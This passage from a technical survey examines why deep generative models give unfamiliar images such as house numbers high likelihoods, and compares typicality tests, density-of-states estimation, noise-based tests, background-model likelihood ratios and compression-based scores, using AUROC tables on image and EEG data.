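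Kim and colleagues extend the argument to tables, whose columns often measure unrelated things. They measure correlation indirectly, by estimating a dataset's intrinsic dimension and dividing it by the number of columns or pixel values. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. The ratio is at most 2% for four standard image datasets and between 39% and 81% for four example tables. They also report that, of the 28 tables on which the flow was not one of the two best methods, 82% had a ratio below one half. That figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for the other 19 tables.

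### Entropy

A second account starts from the average number of bits that a model needs per image. For any source Q of images, this number is the sum of two parts:

average bits under the model = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P_θ)

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, the number of bits that a perfect model of Q would need, and the divergence is the penalty for using P_θ instead. Kim and Yoon take the corresponding expression for the gap between two sources from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem:

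E_P[log p_θ(x)] − E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − KL(P ‖ P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

If the model fits P well, the second term is small, so the outliers have the higher average likelihood whenever their entropy is lower than that of the ordinary data by more than KL(Q ‖ P_θ).

In the 2018 results, the CIFAR-10 model needed about 7,340 bits for a house number, and the model trained on house numbers needed about 6,320. The entropy of house numbers can't exceed the second figure, so the penalty for using the CIFAR-10 model is at least 1,020 bits per image. By this measure, it models house numbers very poorly. It still gives them a higher likelihood than its own photographs, which need about 10,640 bits, because the difference in complexity outweighs the penalty. Some detectors therefore correct the likelihood for the complexity of the image.

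To test the role of entropy, Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise only to the house numbers, then scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on faces. As the noise increased, the AUROC rose from its usual low value to nearly 1. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of about 0.01 was enough, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels. The digits are still easy to read at that noise level, so the model's ranking depends much more on fine texture than on what the picture shows. The experiment helps diagnose the problem but can't serve as a detector, because one would have to know which images are outliers before adding the noise.

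In a further experiment, Kim and Yoon replaced each image with pure noise and gave the flow only the noise. They made the noise stronger the less the image resembled the training data, as measured by a separate, pretrained network. The flow's likelihood then separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.994. Kim and Yoon take this as a sign that entropy affects the likelihood more than content does. The experiment does show that the flow's likelihood falls as noise gets stronger, but the information that separated the two datasets came from the other network, whose similarity score alone reached an AUROC of 0.995.

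The entropy explanation can apply whether the model is correct or wrong. In the Gaussian example with ε = 0.1, the model is exact, the entropies differ by 2.303 in natural logarithms, and the penalty is 1.808, which leaves the gap of 0.495 calculated above. But if Q produces images that P never does, the penalty under a perfect model is infinite, and no difference in entropy can outweigh it. So if CIFAR-10 and the house numbers have disjoint supports, a model that gives house numbers a finite penalty is wrong, and their low entropy explains only why that penalty was too small to keep their average likelihood below that of CIFAR-10 images.

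### Small volumes around simple data

Kamkari and colleagues explain geometrically how high density can occur with low probability. Images of one kind lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values, and simpler images lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions still. A model can give a thin region around such a surface a very high density but very little probability, because the region has almost no volume.

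Their example is a model in three dimensions that mixes two Gaussians far apart from each other. The ordinary one is a flat disc, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The other, where the outliers lie, is a thin needle with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in two. If the needle gets a share δ of the probability, the densities at the two centres have the ratio

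density at the needle / density at the disc = δσ / ((1 − δ)ε)

With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the density is ten times higher at the centre of the needle, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle. If the outliers varied in ten fewer directions than the ordinary data, instead of one fewer, the density ratio would contain (σ/ε)¹⁰ instead of σ/ε. With σ/ε = 100, outliers would then have ten times the density even if they made up only 10⁻¹⁹ of the samples.

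The geometry also explains why models don't give a higher likelihood to outliers that are more complex than the ordinary data. These outliers occupy a larger volume, so a high density there would add up to a substantial probability, and the model would generate such images.

Kamkari and colleagues turned this into a detector. They estimate an image's local dimension, which is the number of directions in which one can move away from the image while staying in the region where the model concentrates its probability. For a flow, they count the directions in which a small change in z has a non-negligible effect on the image. The detector flags an input if its likelihood or its local dimension is low. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as outliers, the AUROC rose from 0.063 to 0.936 for the flow and from 0.064 to 0.944 for the diffusion model. With faces as outliers, the flow's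 AUROC rose only from 0.391 to 0.655. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false alarm rate, and finding that pair requires outliers.

The results support the idea that the region around the outliers has a small volume under the model, but they do not show whether the true density there is also high. Kamkari and colleagues believe it is close to zero, because they find it extremely plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Their account is therefore a version of the view that the model is wrong, and it relies on the findings about local pixel patterns to explain why the errors occur on house numbers.

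They nevertheless object to Zhang and colleagues for blaming a poor fit. They argue that if this were the cause, outliers should not score higher than the model's own samples, which it fits perfectly. But a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave its own samples notably lower likelihoods than handwritten digits. This shows well that a density threshold can fail on real images even with the exact density. It is a weaker objection to Zhang and colleagues, because the flow's distribution includes digits with a tiny probability, whereas the true distribution of clothing may not include them at all. Their explanation also doesn't require the fit to be poor in any ordinary sense, as the counting example shows.

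### Could CIFAR-10 contain a house number?

Whether the models are wrong about house numbers thus depends on whether the CIFAR-10 distribution can produce images of them. Zhang and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that it can't. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles, and we would not expect a house number among them however many images we drew. Zhang and colleagues also say that the assumption can't be tested.

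If none of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images is a house number, we can be about 95% confident that house numbers make up less than one in 20,000 of the distribution. But even a share of 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ would justify the likelihoods that Glow assigns, and no sample anyone could collect would distinguish that share from zero. Both explanations therefore predict the same training data, held-out data and generated images.

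The question is unclear because CIFAR-10 is a finite collection, and its distribution is whatever we imagine the people who assembled it would have produced if they had continued indefinitely. They might eventually have included a close-up of a lorry with a number painted on its side, cropped so tightly that it could pass for a house number. If we model ordinary data with Gaussian sensor noise, every image is possible, whereas defining CIFAR-10 by what its pictures show rules some images out.

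### What a perfect model would fix

If the supports are disjoint, a density threshold on a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would detect every house number, along with digits, faces and any other images that CIFAR-10 can't contain. If the supports overlap, a perfect model might rank house numbers exactly as Glow does, or it might rank them correctly, much as the exact density ranked faces in the earlier experiment where Zhang and colleagues treated a Glow as the true distribution. In either case, it would still miss most outliers that are ordinary photographs, such as repeated frames from a stuck camera.

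We also have no obvious way to tell how close a model is to perfect in this respect. Held-out likelihood, the usual measure of progress, barely changes when a model puts a little probability in the wrong place. In the counting example, the error that reverses the whole ranking lowers the log-likelihood by 0.0145 bits per input. Spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that would be about 0.000005 bits per dimension, too little to show up in the three decimal places that researchers report. We could check the model's likelihoods on house numbers directly, but that only tests it against the outliers we have thought of.

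## Do typicality tests remove the need to describe outliers?

Typicality tests flag inputs with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones, so they could catch house numbers that a model gives unusually high likelihoods. They appear to need no assumption about outliers because they use only ordinary data and a model of it.

The reasoning behind them starts from the fact, mentioned earlier, that samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian never come near its densest point. Let P be a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, and let r be the distance from the centre. Then

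log p(x) = −500 log 2π − r²/2

The log-density of a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian is about −919 at the centre. A sample's squared distance from the centre, r², is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so r² is close to 1,000 and r is close to 31.6. The log-density of samples averages −1,419, with a standard deviation of 22. The density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times that at a typical sample, which puts the centre's log-density 22 standard deviations above the average.

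About 95% of samples from a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian land between radii of 30.2 and 33.0. The density falls with distance from the centre, but the volume of a thin shell at radius r is proportional to r⁹⁹⁹, which grows faster than the density falls until r reaches 31.6. Most people would find an input at the exact centre suspicious, but a density threshold would flag it last because the density is highest there.

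Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that deep generative models can assign high density to inputs they rarely generate. In a model of clothing pictures, an all-black image had the highest density of any input they tried, but they never saw the model generate one.

### The typical set

The entropy H of P is the average of −log p(x) over ordinary inputs. The typical set contains every sequence of N inputs whose own average is within some small ε of H:

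| −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) − H | ≤ ε

If the inputs are independent samples from P, the probability that a sequence of N inputs belongs to the typical set approaches 1 as N grows. This guarantees nothing for a single input, where N is 1. The Gaussian is a special case because the 1,000 coordinates of one input are themselves independent samples. For an input at distance r from the origin, the condition for typicality becomes ½|r² − 1,000| ≤ ε, which describes a shell around radius 31.6.

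Pixels are not independent, so it is unclear whether the argument carries over to images. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) favour typicality as an explanation of the high likelihoods, but they warn that it is hard to extend the typical set beyond simple cases such as independent components and still have samples concentrate in it.

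Typicality tests can fail when P is a mixture. Suppose half of the ordinary inputs come from the standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions and half from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. Their log-densities cluster around −1,420 and −727. The average is −1,073, and no ordinary input comes near it. Outliers from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.65 do, so measured by distance from the average, they are more typical than anything P produces.

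CIFAR-10 has a milder form of this problem. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) compared its images with images of house numbers and found that the CIFAR-10 images had both the highest and the lowest likelihoods. The images that a typicality test ranked as most suspicious were ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds.

### Testing a batch

The test that Nalisnick and colleagues propose takes a batch of M inputs from one source and computes

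| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H |

The typicality test estimates the entropy H as the average of −log p(x) over the training images. To set the threshold, it draws 50 random batches of size M from held-out ordinary images and takes the value that the test statistic stays below for 99% of them.

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and 100% of batches of ten, at a 1% false alarm rate. It flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the low rate to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100. But Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) point out in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the two datasets share no classes, although both come from the same larger collection of small photographs.

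Larger batches help only if the outliers' average log-density differs from that of ordinary data. As the batch size M grows, the test statistic approaches the gap between the two averages, so if the gap is zero, no batch is large enough. The gap was nearly zero for a Glow model trained on celebrity faces. Its likelihoods for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 peaked at almost the same value as those for faces, and the test statistic was smaller for these outliers than for held-out faces.

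An alternative test, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares two batches using a measure of similarity between their members. Here, that measure depended on how the model's log-likelihood changes with each pixel. The table gives the share of ten-image batches that each test flagged when the model was a PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures.

| Test | Ordinary clothing | Handwritten digits | Printed letters |
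|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 4% | 100% | 1% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 5% | 27% | 100% |

Each test almost always catches one kind of outlier but does much worse on the other. The result also depends on the model. The typicality test caught 99% of batches of just two letters when the model was a variational autoencoder instead of a PixelCNN.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan, 2026) presents a more recent batch test that uses a model's internal values. The model is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products in which each node gives the probability of some subset of the variables. The test averages the probabilities at many nodes over a batch and measures how far these averages are from their expected values under P. The circuit's structure lets us compute the expected values exactly, so the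 test needs no held-out data.

They report that the test detects outliers better than typicality does on tabular data and handwritten digits. They also say it can't distinguish between two distributions with the same expected node probabilities. In the simplest circuit for two fair coin flips, for example, the nodes give probabilities of ½, ½ and ¼ whatever the outcome. A source that always produces two heads would therefore pass the test, however many pairs of flips we observed.

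### Testing one input

For a single input, the typicality score is

T(x) = | −log p(x) − H |

Morningstar and colleagues compared this score with the plain likelihood and with their own detector, density-of-states estimation, which uses several statistics. The table gives AUROCs for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10.

| Outliers | Low likelihood | T | Density of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
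| Faces | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 |
| ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 |
| CIFAR-10 flipped left to right | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10 turned upside down | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.533 |

Replacing the likelihood with T greatly improves detection of house numbers but somewhat worsens detection of faces and ImageNet images. Flagging only images with a high likelihood works even better than T against house numbers, because it reverses the ranking in the first column and gives an AUROC of 1 − 0.064 = 0.936. We would choose that rule if we knew that the outliers were simpler than the ordinary images. T trades some of this performance for some power against complex outliers.

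### Which outliers suit the typicality score?

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, T is the best possible score against any Q for which q(x)/p(x) increases with T(x). One such family is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λT(x))

where λ is positive and small enough for q to have a finite total. For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, T is ½|r² − 1,000| and λ must be less than 1. Outside radius 31.6, q falls off like a Gaussian with variance 1/(1 − λ), and inside it has the shape of one with variance 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, about 58% of the outliers land outside that radius, mostly near 33.3, and the other 42% land inside, mostly near 30.2.

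The typicality test therefore assumes an out-distribution. In the Gaussian case, it assumes that some outliers are too far from the centre and others too close to it, and that the ratio q/p is the same for log-densities equally far above and below the average. It also assumes that, among inputs with the same density, outliers are distributed exactly as ordinary inputs are.

The next table compares three detectors on the same Gaussian, each with a false alarm rate of 5%. It gives their detection rates against outliers that are slightly more spread out than P, slightly less spread out, or all exactly √1,000 from the centre.

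| Flag x when its log-density is | Standard deviation 1.05 | Standard deviation 0.95 | Distance √1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 71% | about 0% | 0% |
| far from average in either direction | 61% | 60% | 0% |
| high | about 0% | 74% | 0% |

The middle row is a reasonable compromise if we expect both wide and narrow outliers, but it isn't neutral, because it lowers the detection rate for wide outliers. None of the three detectors catches outliers at distance √1,000, which have T = 0 and therefore score as less suspicious than virtually every ordinary input.

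An extreme example is an input with a first coordinate of √1,000, or about 31.6, and zeros in the other 999. Its log-density is exactly average, but the chance that P produces an input with any coordinate that large is below 10⁻²¹⁵. A detector that checked the largest coordinate would therefore catch this input with practically no false alarms.

However, a standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so we could rotate any ordinary sample into this position. The input is strange only if the individual coordinates mean something, as pixels do, and we can't tell from p(x) alone whether they do.

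Outliers from real datasets can also look too typical. When Bomatter and colleagues used faces as outliers for a CIFAR-10 model, T had an AUROC of 0.421, worse than guessing. The faces' likelihoods overlapped with those of the CIFAR-10 images and were more tightly concentrated.

### Is the typical set an arbitrary choice?

Zhang and colleagues object that the detection problem gives no particular reason to use the typical set. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is flipped 100 times, the most likely sequence is all heads, with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails is about 850 billion times less likely, but there are so many such sequences that a typical set consists of sequences with roughly those proportions and excludes the all-heads sequence.

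If we replace one sequence in the typical set, say 75 heads followed by 25 tails, with all heads, the new set has the same number of members and a slightly higher total probability. If being small and highly probable justifies flagging whatever lies outside a set, we could just as well use the new set, which accepts all heads and flags 75 heads followed by 25 tails. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the typical set is special because its members have nearly equal probabilities, and that the purpose of detection gives no reason to require this.

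The Gaussian shell isn't the smallest set with its probability either. A full ball of radius 33.0 has almost the same volume as the shell between 30.2 and 33.0, because the region inside radius 30.2 makes up only about 10⁻³⁸ of the ball. Uniformly distributed outliers would almost never land in that region, so flagging it is useful only if we expect outliers to be concentrated there.

A person who saw 100 heads in a row would rightly suspect that something was wrong with the coin, but that suspicion relies on an alternative explanation, such as a coin with two heads, under which the sequence is certain. The same person would probably also be suspicious of 75 heads followed by 25 tails, because someone might have switched coins, yet that sequence is perfectly typical. If the coin is fair, every sequence has the same probability, so T is zero even for 100 heads.

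### Does typicality explain the failures or correct them?

Zhang and colleagues also give a different reason why typicality tests work on house numbers. They attribute the high likelihoods to errors in the model and argue that T corrects for those errors by flagging likelihoods far from the training average.

One result from the 2019 experiments fits this view. To test whether an input belongs to the model's own typical set, we should estimate H from images that the model generates. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this with a Glow trained on clothing and detected no batches of printed letters, even with 25 letters in each. When they estimated H from the training images instead, they detected all of them. The version that works therefore compares inputs with the training images. A perfect model would have given the same H either way, so the model's errors affect the test, though this doesn't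 tell us the true density of the letters.

Wang and colleagues replaced the typicality test with a white-noise test. They argue that its success shows that a failed likelihood test doesn't necessarily mean the model is badly calibrated. White noise is a sequence of uncorrelated terms with mean zero and constant variance. As Zhang and colleagues describe the test, it learns a function that turns training images into white noise, applies the function to a new input, and flags the input if the result isn't white noise.

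A test of this kind can find structure that the likelihood doesn't reflect. For instance, a slowly varying sequence and a jumbled one can have the same sum of squares, and hence the same density under a standard Gaussian, but only the slowly varying one has correlated neighbours. But a test that measures only correlations misses other kinds of dependence. If each term has the same magnitude as the one before it but an independent random sign, the terms are dependent but uncorrelated.

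The white-noise test's success shows that the model's outputs contain information that separates the datasets. That could be true whether or not the likelihoods are accurate, so the result doesn't settle the dispute with Zhang and colleagues.

### Several statistics at once

An outlier can have an unusually low value of one term in a flow's log-likelihood and an unusually high value of the other, so that the log-density of z and the volume term cancel out. Morningstar and colleagues found that this explains why a Glow trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 images likelihoods that overlapped with those of faces. When they plotted the two terms separately, they could tell the datasets apart, although Nalisnick and colleagues had called the overlap a fundamental limitation of using the likelihoods.

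Density-of-states estimation takes its name from physics, where the density of states counts a system's configurations that share a given value of some quantity, such as energy. For a flow, the detector computes the log-likelihood and its two terms, estimates from the training images how common each value is, and flags inputs whose values are rare. In the version in the table above, the score is the sum of the logarithms of the three estimated densities.

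This is again a density threshold, but on three numbers instead of 3,072 pixel values. It is optimal for outliers spread uniformly over the possible values of these numbers that otherwise resemble ordinary inputs with the same values. Adding the logarithms also treats the three numbers as independent, although one is the sum of the other two. A second version drops this assumption by learning a boundary around all three together and performs about as well.

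The table for CIFAR-10 shows a clear gain over T on house numbers, faces and ImageNet, but the three statistics barely distinguish flipped photographs from ordinary ones. A photograph flipped left to right usually looks ordinary, so an AUROC of 0.507 is unsurprising. People can often recognise an upside-down photograph easily, but the AUROC is still only 0.533, so this detector would be little help in detecting a camera mounted the wrong way up.

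Morningstar and colleagues derived a bound intended to identify the statistic most informative about typicality. Its values for several statistics were indistinguishable, so they used a combination. This is consistent with the argument that we can't determine which departures to look for from ordinary data alone.

Adding statistics to a typicality test may do little harm when one statistic already separates the data well. With clothing as ordinary data and digits as outliers, adding 10,000 statistics consisting of random numbers lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01. About 80 statistics that made every outlier look perfectly typical were enough to lower it by the same amount. Both results come from one pair of datasets with an initial AUROC of 0.998, so added statistics might do more harm when the initial signal is weaker.

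### Testing the noise behind an image

Bomatter and colleagues use a flow that turns an image into a vector z by solving a differential equation. If the flow is perfect, the 3,072 coordinates of z for an ordinary image are independent samples from a standard Gaussian. A single image therefore gives 3,072 samples to test, much as a batch of inputs would.

Signal in the Noise computes two statistics of z. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the share of coordinates below each value with the share expected under a standard Gaussian. The other measures how uneven the power spectrum of z is by dividing the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean. This ratio is about 1 for white noise and higher when z contains regular patterns. The method converts each statistic to its rank among held-out ordinary images and uses the higher rank as the score.

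The Anderson–Darling statistic would easily flag a z with one coordinate at 31.6 and the rest at zero, since 999 zeros don't look like Gaussian samples. The table gives AUROCs on image datasets. For each training set, all four scores use the same flow.

| Ordinary data / outliers | Low likelihood | T | Density of states | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
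| CIFAR-10 / faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| Faces / CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| Faces / house numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |

The density-of-states detector scores only 0.432 on faces here, compared with 0.976 in the earlier experiments. The flows are different, but image preparation can also matter a great deal. Bomatter and colleagues recount that another method's AUROC on CIFAR-10 and faces fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when researchers shrank the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones. Enlarging blurs images, and the blur is easy to detect. Naming the outlier dataset therefore doesn't fully describe Q.

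On 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images, Signal in the Noise had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for density of states and 0.69 for T. It did worse than both on changes in contrast, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.70 for density of states and 0.69 for T. Artificial fog was also difficult, at 0.64, though T and density of states did slightly worse than guessing.

Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge that no single test detects every form of dependence, and theirs checks only for correlations between coordinates at fixed distances from each other. We can construct outliers that it misses by dividing the 3,072 coordinates of a Gaussian sample into 1,024 groups of three. In each group, we set the third coordinate's sign to positive if the first two coordinates have the same sign, and to negative otherwise. Every coordinate still follows a standard Gaussian and any two are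 independent, so neither statistic can detect much. A test that checked the signs would catch all such inputs with a false alarm rate of 2⁻¹⁰²⁴.

The method also depends on which flow we train, because many different flows turn the same P into the same Gaussian but can differ in which images they map to patterned noise. The trained flow is also imperfect, and leaves visible traces in z of large plain backgrounds, even for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The Anderson–Darling statistic then ranks those images as suspicious.

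### A comparison on brain recordings

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested the same four scores on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. They trained a flow on two-second segments from 19 channels, then altered held-out recordings in ways that could happen by accident in a hospital. The table gives AUROCs for some of these changes.

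| Change to the recording | Low likelihood | T | Density of states | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 125 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.369 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.947 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Filter weakens frequencies below 2 Hz | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.604 |
| Filter weakens frequencies above 45 Hz | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.822 |
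| Filter weakens frequencies above 15 Hz | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

The likelihood behaves much as it does on images. Removing high frequencies makes a recording smoother and raises its likelihood, so T does far better than a low-likelihood threshold. Shuffling channels tends to lower the likelihood, and the low-likelihood threshold beats T on those recordings. Anyone choosing between the two scores has to decide which of these faults matters more.

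Signal in the Noise leads in every row, although on a second EEG dataset density of states narrowly beat it on the strongest low-pass filter and on changes to the reference electrode. Two of the three inventors of Signal in the Noise ran the benchmark, which consists of technical faults. Several of these faults change the correlations within a recording, which may favor a test for correlations. Bomatter and Gouk note that differences between patient populations, another likely source of unfamiliar recordings, are much harder to turn into a benchmark.

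Detection was useful for one of the faults, a wrong sampling rate of 200 Hz. A classifier that labels recordings as normal or abnormal was right 80.5% of the time on ordinary data, but only 67.5% of the time when half of the recordings had this fault. Rejecting the inputs that Signal in the Noise flagged brought accuracy back to 80.7%, and the detector rejected only 1.5% of recordings when all of them were ordinary. The same detector would let through most recordings altered by the mild filter below 2 Hz, where its AUROC is only 0.604.

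## Does a likelihood ratio against a background model solve the problem?

Typicality tests use the model's likelihood but change which values count as suspicious. We can instead train a second density model, called a background model, and divide the first model's likelihood by the second's. This is meant to cancel whatever makes simple images likely under both models.

Ren, Liu and colleagues developed this method in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) to identify bacteria from short pieces of DNA. A classifier for this task will receive many unfamiliar inputs, since an estimated 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria. The researchers trained an autoregressive model on ten genera discovered before 2011 and used 60 genera discovered after 2016 as outliers. The model's likelihood separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.626. This likelihood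 depended heavily on GC-content, the share of a sequence's letters that are G or C, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria.

### How the background cancels

Suppose that every input has a background part x_B and a meaningful part x_S, which Ren and colleagues call semantic. In a picture of a shirt, x_S might be the shirt and x_B the black area around it. If the two parts are independent, then

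p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S)

To train the background model p₀, Ren and colleagues go through each training input and, with probability μ at each position, replace the letter or pixel value with a random one. This should destroy the semantic patterns but preserve general statistics such as GC-content. The detector then computes

log p(x) − log p₀(x) = [log p(x_B) − log p₀(x_B)] + [log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)]

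and flags x when the result is low. If both models fit the background equally well, the first bracket is zero. The second shows how much better the model of ordinary data predicts the semantic part. We never have to find out which pixels are background, because the left-hand side uses only the likelihoods of whole inputs.

Suppose a model of ordinary data uses 160 bits to encode an ordinary picture, 100 for the background and 60 for the object. It uses 130 bits for an outlier, 50 for the background and 80 for the object, so it gives the outlier a higher likelihood. Now suppose a background model uses the same number of bits as the first model for each background, but 90 for either object. The first model uses 30 fewer bits than the background model on the ordinary picture but only 10 fewer on the outlier, so the likelihood ratio ranks them correctly.

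If the two models disagree about backgrounds, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the background model needs 20% more bits than the first model for every background, and the outlier has a busy background that takes the first model 300 bits instead of 50. The first model then saves an extra 20 bits on the ordinary picture and an extra 60 on the outlier. The total savings are 50 and 70 bits, so the outlier looks more ordinary. Some disagreement is likely in practice, because the random replacements also alter background pixels and make them harder to predict.

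The table gives the AUROCs that Ren and colleagues measured. The last column gives the results when they also penalised large weights in the background model, which makes it less likely to learn fine detail.

| Ordinary data / outliers | Likelihood | Ratio | Ratio with weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing / handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 |
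| Known bacteria / later discoveries | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.755 |

The ratio improves detection much more on images than on bacteria. On bacteria it still beat every other method in the comparison on average, but not for every genus. When the outliers were *Dietzia*, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.796 and an ensemble of 20 classifiers had 0.306. When they were *Lelliottia*, a close relative of the training bacteria, the ratio had 0.535 and the ensemble had 0.866.

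### How much should we perturb the data?

If μ is too small, the background model is nearly a copy of the first model and the ratio carries little information, but if μ is too large, the background model learns too little about backgrounds to cancel them. We can't determine the best value from the training data alone.

Ren and colleagues chose μ and the weight penalty by measuring AUROC on different outliers from those in the final test. They used printed letters before testing on handwritten digits, greyscale CIFAR-10 images before testing on house numbers, and genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 before testing on later ones. The method therefore still needed examples of outliers.

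With clothing as the ordinary data, the AUROC on printed letters ranged from 0.358 to 0.798 depending on which of nine settings was used. For users who have no outliers, Ren and colleagues suggest simulating some by randomising 2% of the pixels in ordinary pictures. This led them to a setting with μ = 0.1 that reached 0.958 on handwritten digits, and they conclude that tuning is easy. However, their AUROC on printed letters at the same setting was only 0.414, so a user who relied on the simulated outliers would have had a detector that did worse than chance on letters.

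For bacteria, simulated outliers led to the same setting as real ones. Ren and colleagues made them by randomising 10% of the letters, because the DNA of bacteria from the same family is about 90% identical on average. The simulation therefore relied on biological knowledge of how new bacteria differ from known ones.

### A file compressor as the background model

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, avoid training a second network by using an ordinary lossless image compressor, such as PNG. If the compressor stores x in L(x) bits, we can treat it as a model that gives x a probability of 2^(−L(x)). The log-ratio is then a difference between two numbers of bits:

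S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A higher S is more suspicious. Suppose a model trained on CIFAR-10 uses 3.5 bits per pixel value for a photograph of a dog, and the compressor uses 4.5. S is the difference, −1.0. For a photograph of a house number, they use 2.4 and 2.9 bits, so S is −0.5. S therefore ranks the house number as more suspicious even though its likelihood is higher. S can also catch outliers that are more complex than the ordinary data, such as a busy image for which the two use 5.0 and 5.2 bits, giving a score of −0.2.

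Serrà and colleagues developed this score after finding that compressed size accounts for most of the variation in likelihood. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two across 12 datasets was −0.90 or stronger. Ranking images by compressed size alone gave an AUROC of 0.077 against house numbers, almost the same as the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood.

They describe S as parameter-free, but someone has to pick the compressor. The table gives AUROCs for S with three different compressors, using Glow models throughout.

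| Ordinary data / outliers | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing / handwritten digits | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 / faces | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |

FLIF, the most modern of the three, is nearly perfect on digits, where JPEG2000 does no better than guessing. On Tiny ImageNet, JPEG2000 is clearly the best. These figures are all somewhat optimistic because they compare outliers with the model's training images. With FLIF, the same method separates even held-out CIFAR-10 images from the training images with an AUROC of 0.618.

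*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the complexity correction to diffusion models and reports results comparable to the best detectors based on generative models at the time.

### A model of general images

*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (Schirrmeister et al., 2020) trains the background model on 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection of small photographs. The ratio then compares the likelihood of x as a CIFAR-10 image with its likelihood as a photograph of any kind.

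Schirrmeister and colleagues had good reason to expect much of the likelihood to cancel in the ratio. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and the large collection ranked images by likelihood in almost the same order, with rank correlations above 0.96. They also blended pairs of images, taking the strength of each spatial frequency from one and the position of its waves from the other. The blend looked like the image that supplied the positions, but its likelihood followed that of the image that supplied the strengths. Most of the likelihood therefore reflects texture, which is similar in kind across photographic datasets.

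The next table gives AUROCs for a Glow model of the ordinary data combined with different background models. LSUN contains photographs of rooms and outdoor scenes.

| Ordinary data / outliers | None | PNG | Glow, general images | PixelCNN++, general images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
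| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 |

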